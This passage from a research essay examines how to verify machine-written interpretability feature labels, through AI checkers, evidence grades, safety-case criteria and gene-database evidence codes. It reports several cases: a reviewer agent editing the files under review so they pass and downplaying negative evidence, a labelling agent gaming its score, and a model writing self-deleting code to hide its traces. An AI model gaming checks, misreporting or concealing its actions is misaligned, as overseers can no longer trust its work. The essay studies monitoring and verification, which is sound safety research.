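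In early runs, the reviewer sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and restricted file access largely solved that problem. The reviewer also played down negative evidence in unclear cases. The researchers were watching closely enough to notice these problems, but a team using such an agent to save time might not be. The human comparison is also limited, because the three experts co-wrote the paper and only one of them reviewed each piece of research.

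A rough estimate is that the experts and the agent both missed about 15 problems. The experts found 87 problems, including 67 (57%) of the 118 that the agent found. If they also found 57% of the problems that the agent missed, there were about 87 / 0.57 ≈ 153 problems in total. The experts and the agent together found 138, which leaves about 15. This assumes that the 51 problems only the agent found are all real, and that a problem the agent misses is no harder for a person to see. If people and agents tend to overlook the same problems, more than 15 remain.

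The main worry about letting AI check AI is that they will make the same mistakes. Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 200 are wrong, and each checker misses 10% of the wrong ones. If the agents and checkers make mistakes independently, one checker lets 20 wrong findings through, and a second reduces that to two. Now suppose every checker accepts the wrong reasoning behind half of the wrong findings. The first checker lets through 100 + 10 = 110 and the second still lets through 101, so adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps.

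Some evidence suggests that models from different companies have learned some of the same information, and so could make the same mistakes. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, Claude was the research agent and OpenAI's GPT-5 was the judge, and both could reproduce the "Mary and John" circuit from memory. If the published account were wrong, the agent might repeat it and the judge might approve it. Barez and colleagues warn of a related problem within a single pipeline, where one explainer writes all the labels and repeats a systematic error throughout the dictionary. An agent can also learn to produce labels that score well rather than labels that are accurate, as the labelling agent did when it reworded one label 45 times for a slightly better score.

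MechEvalAgent's results suggest that running code can limit the errors an AI checker shares with the agent that produced the finding. Most of its advantage came from running the code, and a program's output doesn't depend on which arguments the two agents find convincing. An AI checker that reruns experiments, writes new near misses or steers in random directions for comparison is therefore much more useful than one that only reads a report and gives an opinion.

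People can then spend their time measuring how often the AI checker is wrong. In the example with shared errors, the first checker approves 800 correct findings and 110 wrong ones, so 12% of its approvals are wrong. A team that verifies 20 findings a day could check 200 randomly chosen approvals in ten days. It would expect to find about 24 errors, which would put the error rate between roughly 8% and 17%. The team would still not know which of the other 710 findings were wrong, but anyone citing one would know roughly how likely it was to be wrong. This method only works if the team can recognise the errors, and Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent.

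### Which links have been measured

The argument that a backlog leads to claim creep depends on several steps, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Findings arrive faster than people verify them. | Measured for software flaws. Inferred for feature labels, from the size of dictionaries and the low cost of labelling. |
| Agents draw conclusions that their own data contradict. | Measured, in SAEScientist-Bench and by MechEvalAgent. |
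| People use labels to choose which features to examine. | Observed, as in DeLeeuw and colleagues' keyword search. Nobody knows how many important features this misses. |
| People cite unchecked findings because they have nothing better. | Inferred. Press coverage of Mythos Preview went beyond the evidence, but a backlog needn't be the reason. |
| Reviewers in a hurry accept more faulty labels. | Inferred. |
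| AI checkers find errors that people miss. | Measured, on 30 pieces of research. |
| AI checkers share errors with the agents they check. | Partly measured. Two models remembered the same published circuit, but the share of errors in common is unknown. |

Researchers could easily measure how hurrying affects reviewers. They could hide 50 labels they know to be faulty among several hundred good ones, ask reviewers to check 10, 20 or 60 a day, and count how many faulty labels they approve at each speed. They could also give the same labels to an AI checker and compare the faulty ones it approves with those that people approve, to see how much their errors overlap.

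## Rules for deciding when a label may be cited

People can check only some labels, so a developer needs a rule for which checks a label must pass before anyone cites it. Recent proposals mostly agree that the checks should depend on how the label will be used. A researcher choosing which dashboard to open needs very little evidence, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs a great deal.

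### Matching evidence to its use

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) give a worked example from research on self-driving cars in *Output Type Before Quality*. They derived 19 requirements for evidence from four publications on car safety and machine learning, then scored six kinds of explanation method against each requirement. A method got 2 points if its type of output could meet the requirement, 1 if it could partly meet it, and 0 if it couldn't.

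The hazard identification stage has four requirements, so the maximum score is 8. A causal model, which draws arrows from causes to effects, scored 8, and the best non-causal method scored 3. As a share of the maximum score, the gap is (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%. The gap for investigating incidents was 50%. There was no gap for monitoring a car on the road, because an alarm only has to signal that something is unusual.

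A feature's activity can serve as an alarm, but it can't explain why an incident happened, even if the feature's label gets a higher score.

The size of the gaps depends partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They took "causal" to require evidence from interventions, and they accept that other readings would give causal methods less of an advantage. They also warn that evidence of the right type can still be wrong. In their trial on 1,996 driving clips, a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found that all seven kinds of image disturbance affected the car's planned path, but the causal model linked only three of them to changes in the path.

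Readers can't judge whether evidence suits its use unless the document states that use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the argument when it deployed the model or had meant it only as research. They recommend that a safety case state the decision it supports, and that its rigour reflect how severe the harm could be, how widely people use the system, and how easily someone could intervene.

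### Profiles and verdicts

An evidence profile is a short record of what researchers have established about a feature or direction, kept separate from the claim they want to make about it. It has three parts:

- Signal quality: how reliably does the feature's activity distinguish the behaviour from other behaviour?
- Causal validation: does suppressing the feature remove the behaviour, and does strengthening it produce the behaviour?
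- Specificity: does the intervention leave unrelated abilities intact, and does the feature stay inactive on similar but innocent cases?

In the proposal's invented example, a direction has an AUROC of 0.96, so it is nearly always more active on texts showing the behaviour than on other texts, and it passes both causal tests. Nobody has tested competing interpretations of it. The profile still describes the evidence for the proposed meaning as strong, pending that test. This seems too generous, since the missing test is the one most likely to show that the direction means something else.

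Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, is stricter on this point. It holds that a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of evidence. Its *Verdicts* sets out five grades, and each also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Verdict | Main evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim, a prediction that could fail, and one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the component changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random component of the same size |
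| Mechanistically supported | The component is enough to produce the behaviour, affects other behaviour much less, and does so repeatedly |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new kinds of text or in another size of model |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every part does and have confirmed a new numerical prediction |

Two other verdicts are not part of this order. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it. Each verdict also includes the claim's strongest and weakest evidence and the next experiment it needs.

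The framework's makers grade most published circuit findings as "causally suggestive" and a small model that learned modular addition as "validated". *Case Study*, part of the same framework, grades most of any SAE dictionary as "proposed", with the strongest features approaching the next grade. Others might grade the same work differently.

A low verdict doesn't make a feature useless, since staff can still use one at "proposed" to choose which transcripts to read.

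### Tracing a claim to its source

A grade can also give false assurance. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that a study that passes a checklist can look more rigorous than it is. The DeepMind review found an example in the safety case, where one step was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The evidence listed for it was "threat modelling and examples", which would have satisfied a checklist that only required each step to cite evidence. But the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found counterexamples, including a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty code.

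Lan and colleagues want auditors to trace each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. As motivation, they cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study later showed that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared directly. Lan and colleagues also propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results too small for a paper. The system is still a proposal, and they say nobody should rely on it until people have tested and refined it.

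Authors could now follow Lin and Liu's suggestion to state whether a claim about a model's internals is causal, name the method that is supposed to establish it, and list the assumptions involved. Authors would then test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false. For a deception label, one assumption is that the feature stays inactive when a text only discusses deception, which is easy to test.

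Safety-case guidance adds standards for the evidence itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and lists five criteria, which translate into questions about a label as follows.

| Criterion | Question about a feature label |
|---|---|
| Independence | Did the checkers use texts that played no part in writing the label? |
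| Coverage | Did they test weak activations, near misses, and texts on which the feature should be active? |
| Recency | Did they test the version of the model that the company is releasing? |
| Reproducibility | Would another team, or another SAE, give the same result? |
| Representativeness | Do the test texts resemble what the model will encounter in use? |

Many of the safety cases in the review don't state how their evidence meets such criteria. Lee and colleagues also list only six studies that explicitly use evidence from a model's internals. They tried their own templates on a government system for evaluating tenders. This shows that the templates can organise a real case, but it doesn't show how they would work for a feature label.

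### Certifying the autoencoder

One 2026 proposal produces a mathematical guarantee. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how well it still predicts text. They prove that

R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average prediction error on new text, in bits. R(S) is the error with the reconstruction in place and limited to features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. ε is the average change in error caused by the reconstruction, η is the share of new texts that need features missing from the earlier sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in error.

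At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the bound is about 6.21 + 0.92 + 17.0 × 0.0029 ≈ 7.2 bits, and an allowance for sampling error raises it to 7.9. A certificate counts as informative if it is below 17.0 bits, the error of a model that guesses evenly among all possible tokens. At layer 4 the bound is 26.3 bits, so no amount of extra data would make it informative, and the same is true of layers 8, 12 and 16. The tests kept only a fixed number of the strongest features, which not every SAE normally does, and this may have worsened the results at some layers. GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers.

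Beating a random guesser is a low bar. The certificate is informative at layer 20, even though the model's top choice for the next token matched the original model's only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also expressly exclude the meaning of features from what the certificate covers. Swapping the labels "deception" and "soup" would leave every term in the formula unchanged. A certificate can therefore give a reason to distrust an SAE, but it can't support a label.

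| Proposal | How far people have tried it |
|---|---|
| Evidence profiles | An invented example |
| Mechanistic Validity verdicts | Applied by the framework's makers to published circuits and to SAE features as a class |
| Lan and colleagues' traceable claims | On paper |
| Lee and colleagues' evidence criteria | In one government case study, without feature labels |
| SAE certification | Measured on three open models, without testing labels |

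None of these trials measured whether people who follow the rules make fewer false claims.

### A scale with three uses

The scale below combines these proposals with what is known about how labels fail. No organisation has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Check | Browsing | Opening an investigation | Supporting a risk decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts | Show the score, if there is one | 10 fresh texts | Measure false alarms and misses |
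| Near-miss counterexamples | None | 10 texts | At least 60 for each rival interpretation |
| Weak activations | None | Compare the activation's strength with those tested | Report errors at each level of strength |
| Steering in both directions | None | None | Several strengths, with unrelated directions as a control |
| Second autoencoder | None | None | A matching feature, or a matching direction found by another method |
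| Behavioural confirmation | None | The investigation looks for it | Required, from reviewers who haven't seen the features |

The number of near misses determines how much a clean result can show. If a feature stays inactive on all n of them, the 95% upper limit on how often it responds to such texts is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 26% for 10 texts and 5% for 60. Ten texts are enough to expose a badly wrong label, but a risk decision needs closer to 60.

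These limits hold only if the team decides in advance how many texts to use. If a feature responds to 10% of near misses, the chance that it stays inactive on a batch of 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A team that tries up to five fresh batches has a 48% chance of finding a clean one to report. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers statistical methods that remain valid when researchers check results as they arrive and search for counterexamples, as they usually do. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* takes a simpler approach, in which researchers register a prediction before anyone generates the test data.

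A feature has to be steered in both directions because the result from only one can mislead. When Anthropic steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview, turning it down and turning it up both reduced the misbehaviour. A team that had only turned it down would have concluded that the feature simply promotes risky actions.

A second SAE shows whether the feature depends on chance details of one training run. According to *Case Study*, two SAEs trained from different random starting points share few features other than the strongest ones. *Mechanistic Validity* counts a repeat of the same method as replication, which is weaker than agreement between methods with different assumptions. A matching direction derived from contrasting prompts would therefore be better evidence than a matching feature in a second SAE.

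Some of the more demanding checks are unnecessary if the claim is modest. A developer who reports only how often reviewers found problems in flagged transcripts doesn't need steering experiments or a second SAE, but should leave out the feature's label.

The risk report should give each check's result, not just "passed". A result such as "active on 7 of 60 innocent cleanups" lets readers judge for themselves and is harder to produce without running the check. The report should also name the model version the team tested, since Barez and colleagues count consistency between versions as one measure of a stable finding.

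The checks apply to each feature, not to each transcript that it flags, which limits the time triage staff need for them. If the checks in the middle column take 24 minutes per feature, a team could check 50 monitored features in 20 hours, once for each major version of the model, and those features might then flag thousands of transcripts. The checks in the last column could take a week per label. A developer who can't do that for ten labels can cite two, or cite the model's behaviour instead. For comparison, the external review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months.

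Strict rules could also suppress useful early warnings. A feature may be the only sign of a problem that nobody has thought to test for, and a researcher who has to complete a form before investigating it may not pursue it. On this scale, investigators can therefore start before the checks in the middle column are complete. A developer can also publish an unchecked lead if the text presents it as an open question and states what nobody has tested.

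### Testing a "strategic manipulation" label

A feature with this label was active when an early version of Claude Mythos Preview wrote the self-deleting code described earlier. Anthropic's system card for the model reports some of the evidence that the scale requires:

- Held-out texts: the card gives no results.
- Near misses: the card gives no rate for innocent cleanups, which are the most obvious rival explanation.
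- Weak activations: the monitoring pipeline flags only unusually strong activity, which avoids much of the noise.
- Steering: the experiments on these incidents used a different feature.
- Second autoencoder: the features come from one SAE, though the activation verbalizer's description of the step gives some independent support.
- Behaviour: the self-deleting code is there for anyone to read, but the motive is not.

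This is more than enough for browsing and for justifying an investigation, though the self-deleting code would have justified one anyway. It isn't enough to support a risk decision that depends on the model's intent.

The missing tests are fairly easy to design. The team could write 60 tasks in which a model removes traces of its work to avoid notice, and 60 in which it tidies up because a user asked it to. The results would determine what the team could claim in the risk report.

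| Result | What the risk report could state |
|---|---|
| The feature is equally active in both sets. | A feature for removing traces was active. |
| It is active in the covert set and rarely in the other. | A feature that distinguishes covert from permitted cleanups was active. |
| Suppressing it also stops the concealment, while unrelated directions don't and other work is unaffected. | The feature contributes to concealment in tasks like these. |
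| The model also hides its actions in many other tasks, according to reviewers who haven't seen the features. | The model sometimes conceals what it has done. |

In the first case, the team should also change the label. In the last, nearly all the support comes from the model's behaviour, so the report could leave out the feature without weakening the claim.

### How gene databases mark machine-written labels

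Biologists have had a similar problem for decades, because they can sequence proteins much faster than they can test what each one does. Software therefore infers most of the descriptions in public databases. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, attaches an evidence code to every description. According to the *Guide to GO evidence codes*, IDA, "inferred from direct assay", means that the cited paper reports a physical experiment. IEA, "inferred from electronic annotation", means that nobody reviewed the description by hand. Curators usually assess the method that produced an IEA description, but readers generally can't trace the description itself to an experiment.

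IEA descriptions made up 57% of the descriptions of human genes in January 2015, according to *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*. The code lets readers decide whether to rely on them. In *Human xenobiotic metabolism proteins have full-length and split homologs*, for example, researchers ran an analysis on all descriptions, then repeated it without the IEA ones, and again with only the experimental ones. A reader of a system card can't filter feature labels this way, because the card doesn't mark which labels have passed which tests.

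Two of the Gene Ontology's conventions would suit feature labels. *Ten Quick Tips for Using the Gene Ontology* explains that when curators infer a gene's function in one species from evidence in another, they don't use the result as evidence about the species it came from, because that would be circular. It also warns that a missing description doesn't mean a gene lacks the function, just as an inactive deception feature doesn't mean a model is honest.

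Unreviewed descriptions can be wrong very often. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) checked 7,255 protein sequences described as members of 37 well-studied enzyme families. In Swiss-Prot, a manually curated database, the error rate was close to 0% for most families. In three databases that rely mainly on automatic methods, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups that contain these families. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the descriptions in at least one database were wrong.

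Schnoes and colleagues found that 85% of the errors in the automatic database they examined most closely were descriptions more specific than the evidence supported. Typically, the sequence clearly belonged to a broad group of enzymes, but the description named one particular reaction. Labeling a feature "deception" when the evidence supports only "texts about dishonest people" closely resembles this error. They recommend describing a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows, even though many descriptions would then be vague.

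Errors also spread and persisted. One bacterial sequence probably had the wrong enzyme's name, and 11 very similar sequences had the same name, most likely because software had copied it. Almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had wrong descriptions, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. When the researchers later rechecked 111 of the wrong descriptions, only three had been corrected.

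These results don't show that evidence codes prevent errors. Schnoes and colleagues recommend the codes, but they compared curated databases with automatic ones, and Swiss-Prot contains more of the proteins that biologists already understand. They also chose groups in which similar enzymes do different things, which makes automatic descriptions more error-prone. The problem doesn't seem confined to those families. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports laboratory tests of 122 sequences from a different enzyme class, and the researchers infer that at least 78% of that class may have the wrong description.

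Human review isn't always better than software, however. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, took descriptions from a 2008 release and looked at what had happened to them by 2011:

reliability = confirmed / (confirmed + rejected or removed)

A description counted as confirmed if a new experiment supported it. Electronic descriptions scored 0.52. Those that curators had written without direct experimental evidence scored 0.33, or 0.58 after the researchers excluded one evidence code with many withdrawn mouse descriptions. Curators can remove a description for reasons other than error, so the scores don't measure the share of descriptions that were true. Still, they suggest that readers would learn little about a feature label from a mark such as "reviewed by a person". A useful mark would name the test, for example "strategic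 manipulation (machine-written, near misses untested)". It would also need to stay with the label whenever someone copies it, which is easier with a short code than with a paragraph of warnings.

Feature labels differ from gene descriptions in several ways. A biologist can establish what an enzyme does by mixing it with the right chemical and measuring the reaction, but no such experiment can establish whether a direction in a model's activations means "strategic manipulation". Training an SAE creates its features, and training it again creates somewhat different ones, whereas proteins exist whether or not anyone lists them in a database. Similar proteins often share an ancestor, which gives biologists a reason to copy descriptions between them, and nothing comparable links similar features in unrelated models. A description may take years to correct, and a protein's function stays the same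 during that time, but a model may be obsolete within months.

### Raising an alarm and clearing a model

If developers apply the middle and last columns of the scale consistently, a weak signal can justify starting an investigation but cannot count as evidence that a model is safe.

The reason is the cost of each mistake. Suppose reading a flagged transcript takes two hours, and missing a real case of deception would cost the equivalent of 1,000 hours. Reading is worthwhile if the chance of deception is greater than

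2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

In the earlier base-rate example, an active feature raised that chance to 2.9%, well above the threshold.

A developer that cites an inactive feature as evidence that a model isn't being deceptive needs to know how often the feature misses deception. By the same formula used for near misses, a feature that is active in each of 60 known cases of deception could still miss up to 5% of similar cases, and the developer would have to argue that the cases it fears are similar. No deception feature described so far has come close to that result. Under this rule, Anthropic couldn't have cited the absence of concerning features as evidence that Mythos Preview had come across a leaked answer by accident.

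The rule also limits the effect of a developer's incentives. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to present inactive features as good news, and to blame the SAE when desirable features are missing. If inactive features never count in a model's favour, the company gains nothing by choosing features likely to stay inactive.

An asymmetric rule could give developers a reason to monitor less. Monitoring more features produces more chance alarms, and if nothing could cancel them, careful monitoring would make every model look worse. Investigators therefore need a way to cancel an alarm using other evidence, such as the commands a model ran or its behaviour when they repeat the task with the suspected motive removed. Publishing how often each feature is active on ordinary transcripts would also let readers see how many alarms to expect from a harmless model.

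The lower standard applies only to the decision to investigate. A claim such as "The model was aware that its action was deceptive" needs as much evidence as a claim that makes the model look better. If a developer publishes it based on an unchecked label, policymakers could act on a false accusation, and staff might retrain the model to fix a fault it never had.
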